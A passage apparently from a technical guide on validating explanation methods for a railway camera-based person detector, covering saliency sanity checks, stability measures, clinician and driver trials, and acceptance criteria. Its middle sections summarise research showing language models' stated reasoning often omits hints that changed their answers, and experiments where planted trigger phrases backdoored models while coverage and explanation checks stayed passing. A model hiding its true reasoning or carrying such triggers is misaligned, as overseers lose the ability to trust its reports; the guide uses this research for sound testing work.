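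With two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird in the picture remained visible in the map after several layers had become random. However, the signs, which distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it, became scrambled almost at once, a change that someone looking only at the bright areas would have missed.

#### Later revisions of the check

Later work accepted the basic idea but weakened the conclusions about individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues cite a study in which Integrated Gradients passed once the researchers kept the signs of its attributions.

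Binder and colleagues identified two faults in using the randomisation check to rank explanation methods. First, the usual score is higher when a method's maps from before and after the weights change are less similar. Two maps of pure noise are always dissimilar, so noise scores very well. Second, the check randomises layers from the output backwards, and while the early layers are intact, they still discard some parts of the picture, such as the smooth surface of a lake. Later layers cannot respond to what has been discarded, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after, which lowers its score. In their own masking test, Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check.

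For the railway, the closest evidence comes from object detectors. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four explanation methods to three detectors and scored how the maps changed, out of a maximum of 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, two methods scored 5 and two scored 1, partly because their maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The result depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. The scores came from visual inspection of only 15 pictures, so small differences mean little, but a supplier cannot rely on a pass obtained with another detector.

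The check is best used to reject explanation methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the model's parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. If the explanation map for a railway image still outlines people after every weight has been randomized, the supplier needs a very good reason to keep the method. If the map changes, that only justifies testing the method further.

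The same review describes a more demanding test, in which researchers apply the explanation method to a model whose reasoning they already know and compare the explanation with that reasoning. The points system for freezing switches would be a suitable model. The developer's test with planted shortcuts applies a similar idea to pictures.

### Measuring stability

A stable explanation stays nearly the same when the input changes in ways that do not matter. To test this, the railway's team could make five copies of each picture, with a 2% change in brightness, a little sensor noise or a shift of two pixels. It would keep only the copies for which the component's confidence stays within 0.05 of the original, because a map should change if the output changes. If a copy was shifted, the team would shift its map back before comparing it with the original picture's map.

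To compare two maps, the team takes the most strongly marked tenth of each and calculates

overlap = (area marked in both maps) / (area marked in at least one map).

Suppose the picture has 1,000 patches and each map marks 100. If the maps share 80 patches, together they cover 120, and the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. If they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Two unrelated maps would share about 10 patches, for an overlap of about 0.05.

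A workable limit is an overlap of at least 0.6, meaning at least 75 of the 100 patches are the same. A picture passes if all its copies reach this limit, and at least 95% of pictures should pass. To demonstrate that at 95% confidence, the team needs 59 independent pictures with no failures, or 93 with at most one. This limit is a judgement, and the railway should check it with drivers. If drivers start to confuse one object with another at an overlap of 0.7, the limit is too low.

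A map can easily be stable without being faithful. One that always marked the middle of the picture would have a perfect overlap of 1, and an edge detector would also score well. Stability still matters because the driver sees a new picture 30 times a second, and a mark that jumps between a person and a bush doesn't help. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes too small for people to see altered the maps, so a supplier should not assume that small changes are harmless.

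### Testing whether people decide better

A faithful and stable mark may still not help the driver. Researchers measure understanding with two main tasks. In the first, people predict what the model will output for a new case, an ability ISO/IEC calls simulatability. In the second, people see the output and decide whether to accept or overrule it. For the railway, developers and assessors should do the first task because they need to anticipate the component's behaviour. Drivers should do the second because deciding whether to accept the output is their job.

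In both tasks, one group sees the explanation and a comparable group does not. Testers must report results for right and wrong outputs separately, because an overall score can be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 alarms are correct. Drivers who see no mark accept 80% of both correct and false alarms, so they rightly accept 64 and rightly reject 4, making 68 correct decisions. Drivers who see a mark accept 90% of both, so they rightly accept 72 and rightly reject 2, making 74 correct decisions. The second group scores six points higher but is no better at telling a real alarm from a false one.

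#### Clinicians and a biased model

The most relevant trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help people notice when a model relies on the wrong feature. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used written descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. A randomly selected group also saw heat maps.

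Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have helped moderately, but they clearly did not undo the damage.

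University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The map explaining its prediction highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A map can faithfully show that a model is relying on the wrong features, and experienced professionals may still follow the prediction. A driver with two seconds to look at a mark on a platform lamp could easily make the same mistake. The trial used written cases instead of real patients, and clinicians with more training in reading the maps might have done better.

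#### Simple models and apartment prices

An interpretable model does not automatically solve this problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and either its full calculation or only its result. The fifth had no model. The two models gave identical predictions for every apartment in the test, so any difference between the first four groups came from how the model was presented.

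People who saw the full calculation of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-input model. The model's predictions were much too high for unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the calculation were less likely to correct these mistakes.

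The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared for participants who also saw a note that an apartment was unusual. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the calculation were better at correcting mistakes than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so the effect may differ in size for train drivers. But understanding the model better did not lead to better decisions, which is a strong reason to test the two tasks separately. The experiments also suggest that a plain warning such as "dirty lens" may help a driver more than a detailed map.

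#### Newer trials and reviews

Recent results are mixed, and most gains are small. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, or following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by type of data. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the trial does not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

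The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added. The last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

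There is also evidence that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation moved them towards the right answer. Something similar could happen in the cab if a mark on a bush makes the driver look again and notice a person next to it.

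The review of 57 studies also found over-reliance in some cases, especially when explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time. Drivers responding to an alarm have little time, so results from clinicians who can study a scan for five minutes may be too favourable for the railway. The supplier should run its trial with the same time limits drivers face in service.

#### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

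Trials often ask participants whether they found an explanation clear or trustworthy. The answers are useful for designing a display, but they cannot replace measuring participants' decisions. In another study from the imaging review, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for clarity and trust. The study was only a survey, so it could not show whether Grad-CAM would have improved their diagnoses. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they had collected (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

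*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a better design, recording both how often participants use the AI's predictions and how much they say they rely on it. The railway should do the same and ask for opinions only after the last decision, so that the questions do not influence the drivers.

Adding a third group that sees deliberately wrong explanations makes the trial more informative. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors, so that the explanations looked normal but were false. For the railway, the simulator could mark the wrong object. If drivers brake, release the brakes and rate the display the same way whether the mark is correct or misplaced, they are reacting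 to the presence of a mark and ignoring where it is.

### Reasons that a language model gives for its answers

The railway's language model for the rule book can give explanations that are far easier to read than any heat map. When a member of staff asks how fast a train may pass a damaged signal, the model replies with a speed, a rule number and three sentences of reasoning. That reasoning may be correct even if it isn't how the model reached its answer.

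The ISO/IEC specification distinguishes rationales from justifications. A rationale is the information on which a decision was actually based. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it played any part. The specification counts both as explanations, so a supplier could meet a contract that asks only for "explanations" with text unconnected to how the model works.

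Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often a model's reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, therefore, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what determined the answer.

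Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hints were also artificial, and a model's stated reasoning may be more complete when a problem requires many steps that it has to write down. The result is still enough to reject the assumption that stated reasoning is faithful by default. A supplier who claims that it is faithful should have to prove it for its own model and kind of question.

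The railway can copy the test by adding the hint "my supervisor thinks the limit is 60 km/h" to several hundred questions and counting the answers that change. It also repeats the questions without the hint, because some answers vary between runs anyway. Among the answers that the hint changed, it counts how many mention the supervisor.

In a second test, the team edits the evidence. If the model cites a rule with a limit of 40 km/h, the team changes the number in the supplied text to 50 and asks again. If the model still answers 40 and cites the same rule, the answer must have come from somewhere other than that text, perhaps from an older rule book in the training data.

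User trials cannot replace these tests. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or the diagnosis with its chain of thought. Comparing the three groups can show which format helps radiologists most, but not whether the chain of thought produced the diagnosis.

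The type of explanation the railway should accept depends on who will use it. Staff can use the stated reason as a justification if the display also shows the original rule, because they can then check the answer themselves. An investigator who wants to know why the model gave a dangerous answer needs the complete input, the documents that the search program returned and the exact model version to rerun the question with parts removed. The model's reasoning can suggest which parts to remove first, for example if it mentions an outdated rule or the supervisor's opinion, but the investigator still has to test both if it mentions neither.

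### A test protocol for the railway component

The supplier and the railway can run the tests from least to most effort and stop as soon as the explanation method fails. They begin with clear pictures taken in daylight with a clean lens, which rules out bad weather as the cause of a bad explanation. The railway chooses the pictures at random before anyone has seen the explanation maps.

1. **Record the set-up.** The supplier records the versions of the component and the explanation method, the colour scale, and the rule for turning a map into a mark. A different colour scale can make a weak region look important.
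2. **Randomise the weights.** The team replaces every weight in a copy of the component and makes maps for 50 pictures, using the output for "person" even where the copy reports nobody. It rejects the method if the maps still outline people in more than a few of them.
3. **Look for planted shortcuts.** Engineers use the maps to sort the ten specially trained versions from the developer's requirement.
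4. **Cover the marked region.** For 93 independent detections, the team covers an area the size of the person where the map is strongest, then equal areas elsewhere. It uses blur, the average colour and an estimate from the surroundings as fillings. The drop in confidence must be at least 0.3 larger for the marked area with all three fillings, and at most one detection may fail.
5. **Change the real scene.** In 30 staged pairs, a volunteer adds or removes one item, such as reflective strips or a rucksack. The team compares the change in confidence with the importance that the map gave to the item.
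6. **Measure stability.** The team uses the overlap limit of 0.6 on another 93 pictures and again allows one failure.
7. **Run the driver trial.** Sixty drivers see alarms in a simulator, 20 without a mark, 20 with the component's mark and 20 with a mark that is sometimes on the wrong object. The alarms include people, plastic bags and bushes in random order.

The size of the driver trial must be chosen carefully because answers from the same driver tend to be similar. If a group of 20 drivers each responds to 20 false alarms, it gives 400 answers. If the correlation between answers from one driver is 0.1, these provide about as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 138 independent answers. Suppose drivers correctly release the brakes at 50% of false alarms without a mark and at 65% with it. The 95% interval for the gain is then about 3 to 27 points, which is enough to show that the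 mark helps but too wide to show precisely how much.

The trial must also show that drivers don't dismiss real people as false alarms more often than the railway allows. A mark that makes drivers quicker to release the brakes for a plastic bag could also make them quicker to do so for a child, which would be a bad trade even if the overall share of correct decisions improved.

Several results suggest that an explanation is only plausible:

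| Observation | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Maps look the same after every weight has become random | The method traces edges in the picture | Replace the method |
| Covering a nearby object lowers the confidence as much as covering the marked one | The map marks what people expect, or the component uses both objects | Remove each object from the real scene |
| The map beats a random region with black filling only | The filling disturbs the component | Repeat with other fillings or staged pairs |
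| The maps for "person" and "signal post" are nearly identical | The map shows general attention instead of the reasons for one output | Use a method tied to a single output |
| Drivers praise the mark but do equally well when it is on the wrong object | Drivers ignore the position of the mark | Change the display or the training, then repeat the trial |
| A language model cites the same rule after the team has changed the rule's content, and its answer stays the same | The answer came from another source | Test the model without the rule |

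## Testing explanations under changed conditions

The team first tested the railway component's explanations on clear daylight pictures. A mark that passes those tests may still mislead the driver on a wet night, so the team has to repeat the tests in the cells where it measured the miss rate. A component can still find people in a new condition even when its explanations are no longer faithful. An explanation can also suggest that the component depends on something the test cells do not vary.

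Suppose the component misses 0.6% of people in rain at dusk (all the railway numbers in this section are illustrative). In dry daylight, covering the region that the explanation map marks removes 66% of the component's confidence. In rain at dusk, covering the marked region removes 20%, barely more than the 18% removed by covering a random region of the same size. The component still finds people in these conditions, but the map is nearly useless, and testers could not tell this from the miss rate.

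The limit for the covering test may need adjusting, because confidence is often lower in bad conditions. If confidence at night starts at 0.58, covering the correct region might lower it by 0.38 and covering another region by 0.10. The difference of 0.28 falls below the earlier limit of 0.3, so the test fails even though the map is correct. Comparing the shares of confidence lost, 66% and 17%, avoids this problem. The test needs 93 detections in each of the nine cells, or 837 in total.

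The team should also make maps for some of the people the component missed, using its score for "person" even where that score is below the threshold. Otherwise the test covers only the people in each cell who are easier to detect.

### The competence envelope

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) combines the two kinds of test. It is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

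They describe operating conditions as a space with four axes: drift, scarcity of training data, contamination (wrong labels or deliberate tampering) and loss of computing resources. Each point ω in this space is one combination of conditions. The competence envelope is the region where predictions and explanations are both good enough:

C = {ω : R(ω) ≥ r₀ and F(ω) ≥ f₀},

where R is the reliability of the predictions, F is the fidelity of the explanations, and r₀ and f₀ are the limits. For the railway, the envelope would be the set of cells in which the component passes both the miss-rate test and the explanation tests.

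In most of the experiments, R is conformal coverage. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and coverage is how often that set contains the right answer. The researchers use separate calibration data to set a cutoff that gives 90% coverage, and they accept 88% or more in a new condition.

For explanations, they list how strongly the model relies on each feature and compare this list, φ, with a reference list, φ₀:

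S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀), and F = 1 − S.

S is 0 if the proportions are the same, and the limit is 0.20. Suppose the railway's maps put 70% of their weight on the body, 20% on a reflective vest and 10% on the surroundings by day. At night, the body gets 20% and the vest 70%, while the surroundings stay at 10%. The cosine is 0.29/0.54, so S is 0.46, far above the limit.

The night maps in this example could be entirely accurate. S measures whether the model relies on the same features as before, while the covering test measures faithfulness. A railway that adopted the envelope would need both measures.

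#### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper's main theorem concerns two models that no test of their predictions can tell apart. Suppose two railway components are identical except that one also reacts to a certain yellow sign, which appears in no test picture. If s(x) is the first component's score for picture x, the other's score is

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x),

where v(x) is 0 without the sign and 1 with it, and W is a large weight. Both components give the same output for every test picture, so their miss rates, coverage and all other statistics from the test are equal. Once the sign appears on the line, the second component may fail.

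Formally, for any fidelity gap β between 0 and 1 and any accuracy loss γ below one half, there are two such models where the first has F = 1 and the second has F of at most 1 − β and is at least γ less accurate in use. Shakhovska and colleagues built an artificial pair with equal accuracy (82.4%) and coverage (88.2%) in testing. When the hidden feature was active, the second model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. A further theorem covers features that are almost absent from the test data, for which the predictions differ only slightly.

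The proof assumes that the tester uses only the inputs, right answers and outputs from the original test data, and that the explanation measure can detect reliance on a feature that never appeared there. The second assumption holds for a linear model, where the tester can read the weight on that feature, but not for a heat map of an ordinary railway picture, which cannot highlight a sign that is not in the picture. If the tester added the sign to some test pictures, the faulty component's misses would reveal the fault without any explanation measure.

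The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Calculating more statistics from the same test pictures cannot reveal a dependence on something absent from all of them. The railway can look inside the model or add new conditions to the test, and it should probably do both. The theorem shows that such a pair can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that ordinary models usually contain such a hidden feature.

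#### The experiments

The main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A simple linear model predicted from the text whether people would forward a message often. The researchers trained it on January 2026 messages and tested it on each month up to May, with training sets of 300 to 4,000 messages. These are the four extremes:

| Test month | Training messages | Coverage | S | Limits met |
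|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 95.3% | 0.13 | Both |
| January | 300 | 90.6% | 0.33 | Coverage only |
| May | 4,000 | 81.0% | 0.13 | S only |
| May | 300 | 84.3% | 0.33 | Neither |

Only four of the 25 combinations of month and training size meet both limits. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that each test detects failures that the other misses. A second experiment with 36,642 Reddit posts about climate showed the same pattern.

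However, this is partly due to the experiment's design. For each training size, S is the same every month because it depends on the model's weights, which do not change when the model processes later messages. The explanation test therefore could not have responded to drift.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a rare phrase in 80% of the often-forwarded training messages. Adding the phrase to other messages made the model misclassify 88% of them, compared with 28% for a model trained without the planted phrase. Accuracy on validation data containing the same planted phrase rose from 73% to 89% and coverage stayed at 90%, so neither measure revealed the problem. The rise in S from 0.10 to 0.18 is a useful warning to anyone tracking it, but 0.18 is below the paper's limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have stayed within the envelope.

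The result was worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A planted phrase eventually controlled its answer in every case, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88 and 90%. The explanation test, which also used clean messages, did not reveal the phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their method. They ran the experiment only once for each amount of planting.

The explanation test gave an earlier warning than coverage when the researchers compressed the Telegram model. This result is more encouraging for the railway, since the supplier has to convert its model for the cab computer. When the researchers deleted the 70% of weights closest to zero, S reached 0.26 while coverage stayed at 88%. Coverage fell below its limit only when they deleted 85% or more.

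The researchers also checked whether the explanation measure, S, helps predict a model's error rate. On Reddit, the prediction measures alone explained 57% of the variation in error, and adding S raised this to 67%. On Telegram, the increase was only from 74.8% to 75.5%, so S added useful information in one of the two data sets. None of the experiments used a camera-based detector, so the railway can use the idea of two limits for each condition but has to find its own values.

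### Driving explanations without a picture

Removing the picture completely is a more severe version of the covering test. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 pictures and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models on clear pictures, on pictures degraded in 15 ways (including fog, darkness, water on the lens and a failed camera), and on entirely black pictures.

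The table shows accuracy on questions about what an object in the scene is doing, each with three possible answers:

| Model | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Guessing would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clear pictures. The first three models scored about as well without visual input as with it. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models combined these clues with general knowledge of traffic.

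The models also had to explain their answers, and another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the results. GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do scored 75.8 out of 100 with clear pictures, 75.4 with degraded ones and 73.2 with black ones. The result with black pictures shows that its score hardly depended on the camera. Without that test, an engineer might have mistaken the small loss in fog and darkness for robustness. An explanation that describes a car facing left in a black picture is false, even if it would be plausible on most streets.

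Most models mentioned the degradation only when the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the condition in the question, for instance by asking about objects "in the snowy day", accuracy often fell (by 13 percentage points for GPT-4o in darkness). Some models then responded that they could not determine the answer. In a vehicle, such a response is better than an invented answer, although both count as wrong in a simple accuracy score.

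These models are old, and newer ones may rely more on the picture. The researchers also preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single picture, which may have raised its score. Equal totals do not prove that a model ignored clear pictures, because it may have got different questions right each time, so a tester should compare the answers one by one.

Suppose the railway's supplier offers a vision-language model that describes each alarm in words, such as "person in an orange vest between the rails". The team can give the model black pictures and pictures of empty track, tell it that the alarm has sounded, and count how often it still describes a person. The team should then repeat the test with pictures showing increasingly thick fog to check whether the model starts to report that the image is too unclear to describe.

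### What heat maps reveal about shortcuts

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) shows how an explanation can reveal a shortcut. The study examined networks that look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It followed the common practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH collection used in the Zech study, so any difference between the sources could serve as a sign of the disease.

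On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Heat maps suggested a possible reason, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

To test these suspicions, DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the network's odds for COVID-19 in the positive image by a factor of about 280, more than any random patch did. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images. This raised the odds by a factor of about 700, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These results come from individual images, so they show that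 the network can react to these features but not how large the effect is on average.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on outside test data alone. Both of its data collections contained differences in patient position, so a network could use these differences in either one and still appear to work at a new hospital. Similarly, a railway component that relies on reflective vests would pass a test on another line if the test pictures there also showed only track workers.

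#### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reached a much less hopeful result. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in some of the training sets: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its prediction to the class associated with that shortcut for more than 85% of them. In a sound model, the share was below 10%.

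If an image contained the tag or the stripes, a faulty model's heat maps usually marked them. On images without the shortcut, the maps did not clearly show that the model depended on it, and all the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. The maps could also wrongly suggest that a sound model used the shortcut. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sound model's maps scored 0.76 and the faulty model's 0.71, so a tester who relied on them would have identified the wrong model as faulty.

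The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
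| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Only people who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model. The other explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 would not stop a project.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some post hoc explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The planted-shortcut test from the developer's requirement can show whether the supplier's method is one of them.

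The COVID-19 result is compatible with this evidence because DeGrave and colleagues looked for visible features, knew that a diagnosis should depend on the lungs, and already had reason to distrust the data. A railway engineer has a similar advantage when the feature is a lamp or a vest, but is much less likely to notice that every picture with a person is slightly sharper than the others.

For properties like sharpness, a direct check of the data may work better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a network that detects only sharpness can separate positive from negative X-rays, sharpness is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals assembled. Somebody still has to think of each property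 in advance.

### From a suspicious map to a controlled test

A heat map should therefore lead to an experiment before anybody changes the component. Take the earlier case of night pictures that show only track workers in reflective clothing. Suppose the component misses 0.8% of people at night, but in 85 of 100 night detections the strongest part of the map lies on a reflective vest. By day, this happens in 20 of 100. The team can proceed as follows:

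1. **State the suspicion as a prediction.** The engineers write down that the miss rate at night will exceed 1% when people wear no vest, and that it will change little by day.
2. **Change only the suspected feature.** The same volunteers stand in the same places with and without vests, in random order. Some encounters use a matt vest of the same colour, to separate the effect of the reflection from that of the vest's shape.
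3. **Start small.** With a true miss rate of 1%, five or more misses in 100 independent encounters would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If the true rate is 12%, the team will see at least five misses more than 99% of the time.
4. **Measure the size of the effect.** In 1,000 encounters of each kind, the component misses 8 people with vests and 120 without.

The miss rate rises from 0.8% for people in vests to 12% for people without them. If 70% of the people on the line at night wear no vest, the component will miss 0.3 × 0.8% + 0.7 × 12% = 8.6% of everyone there, although it passed its night test. The team adds clothing to the ODD as a factor with two levels, which doubles the number of cells from 108 to 216. The supplier collects night pictures of people in ordinary clothes and trains a new version, which the team tests with new encounters.

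If the miss rate had stayed at 0.8% without vests, the map might have been wrong, or the component might use the vest when there is one and the body when there is not. The covering test can help decide between the two, but in either case the vest would be no reason to retrain the detector.

### Four possible outcomes

The team records both results for every cell. An explanation passes if it is faithful and stable and marks something the component should rely on.

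| Miss rate | Explanation | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The component works in this condition, for the features that the test pictures contain | Keep the cell and repeat both tests after any change to the model |
| Passes | Fails | The explanation method fails here, or the component uses a shortcut | Repeat the covering test, then change the marked feature in a real scene; replace the method or retrain the component according to the result |
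| Fails | Passes | The component uses the right features but cannot detect them well enough | Use the maps to look for the cause, then collect more data, improve the camera or exclude the condition from the ODD |
| Fails | Fails | The input may be faulty, or the condition may lie beyond what the component has learned | Check the camera, the labels and the conversion first; if they are sound, return the component to the supplier or exclude the condition |

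A low miss rate with a failed explanation needs the most care, because a team under time pressure will be tempted to treat it as a display problem. If the map is wrong, the railway can switch off the mark in that condition and keep the alarm, provided the driver can work safely without the mark. If the map correctly shows a shortcut, the low miss rate applies only while the shortcut is present. The team should leave the cell open until the controlled test shows which is true.

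## Deciding on acceptance and handing over the component

After the tests, the railway has a miss rate and an explanation result for each cell the team covered. At whatever stage its sector's rules place acceptance, the railway can accept the component, accept it for a narrower ODD, accept it with a runtime monitor, or return it to the supplier for more development.

The component cannot be accepted unconditionally because it missed 60 of 1,000 people (6%) at night with a dirty lens, and the limit is 1% in every cell. All the railway numbers in this section are illustrative.

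### A component that fails at night with a dirty lens

Narrowing the ODD takes the least work. The sweep suggested a limit of 3% dirt on the lens for night use, though this needs to be confirmed with further encounters. Someone would also have to keep the lens that clean. A crew can wipe it before dark, but an hour of slush may put it over the limit before the next stop, and the driver cannot see the lens from the cab.

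A runtime monitor could measure the dirt during the journey, switch off the alarm above 3% and tell the driver to slow down. If it detects 90% of the lenses that are too dirty, the component would miss people without any warning to the driver in 0.1 × 6% = 0.6% of encounters in this cell, which is below the limit. This calculation assumes that the component misses the same share of people whether or not the monitor detects the dirt. If the monitor mainly fails to detect small smears in the middle of the glass, and the component misses 20% of the people behind them, the rate rises to 2%. The team therefore has to test the monitor and the component on the same pictures.

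The railway also has to count how often the monitor switches off the alarm. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a train that recognises signals by camera. One version was perfectly safe because the detector kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train stopped early and made no progress. The researchers therefore measured distance travelled as well as safety. A dirt monitor that switched off the alarm every winter evening would also meet the safety limit, but it would leave the railway without a working alarm during those hours.

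Some faults require further development. If the component detects reflective vests instead of people, a monitor would have to recognise a person without a vest, which is the task the component failed at. For the dirty lens, a sensible decision is to accept the component with the 3% limit and a tested monitor, and to ask the supplier for more night pictures taken with dirty lenses before the next version.

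The railway must also decide what to do about each untested cell. It can test the cell, exclude it from the ODD, or accept it with a written reason signed by the engineer who accepts the risk.

If the company later wanted to run trains without drivers, it would need a different basis for the limits. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU Regulation 402/2013 allows a simplified approval when a vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. Comparing the two requires data on drivers, but few measurements existed of how well they detect obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from controlled experiments, recording reaction time and distance to the obstacle at different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. A fair comparison would test drivers and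 the vision system under the same conditions, because drivers may also do worse with a small, dark obstacle.

### What the supplier hands over

The train builder's engineers will connect the component without having seen the tests. They need at least these items:

| Item | Example for the railway component |
|---|---|
| Model version | Numbers that identify the original and converted weights, the software that scales the pictures, and the detection threshold |
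| ODD | Ranges for all factors, including the limit of 3% dirt at night |
| Results per cell | Encounters, misses, false alarms and the source of the pictures, such as "60 missed of 1,000, staged" |
| Untested cells | A distant person on a rainy night with a clean lens, for instance |
| Known failures | Stored pictures of people whom the component missed, with the suspected cause |
| Explanation limits | In rain at dusk, the mark does no better than a random region, so the display must hide it |
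| Assumptions about sensors | Camera model, exposure settings, 30 pictures a second, and 100 pixels for an object one metre tall at 100 metres |

Engineers can easily break the assumptions about sensors without noticing. If the train builder fits a wider lens that halves the size of everything in the picture, an adult at 600 metres shrinks from 28 pixels tall to 14. The smallest adult in the tests, at 1,000 metres, was 17 pixels tall. A distance of 600 metres is still within the ODD, but the component has never processed an adult that small.

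The supplier should hand over the counts from its tests instead of a list of passes, since another buyer may set a stricter limit or operate in more snow. The counts matter even more to a buyer who cannot test the component on its own. *Evaluate*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI systems, notes that an agency may have to integrate a purchased component before formal testing can begin. Such a buyer depends on the supplier's results and should require them in the contract.

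### Turning the documents into a safety argument

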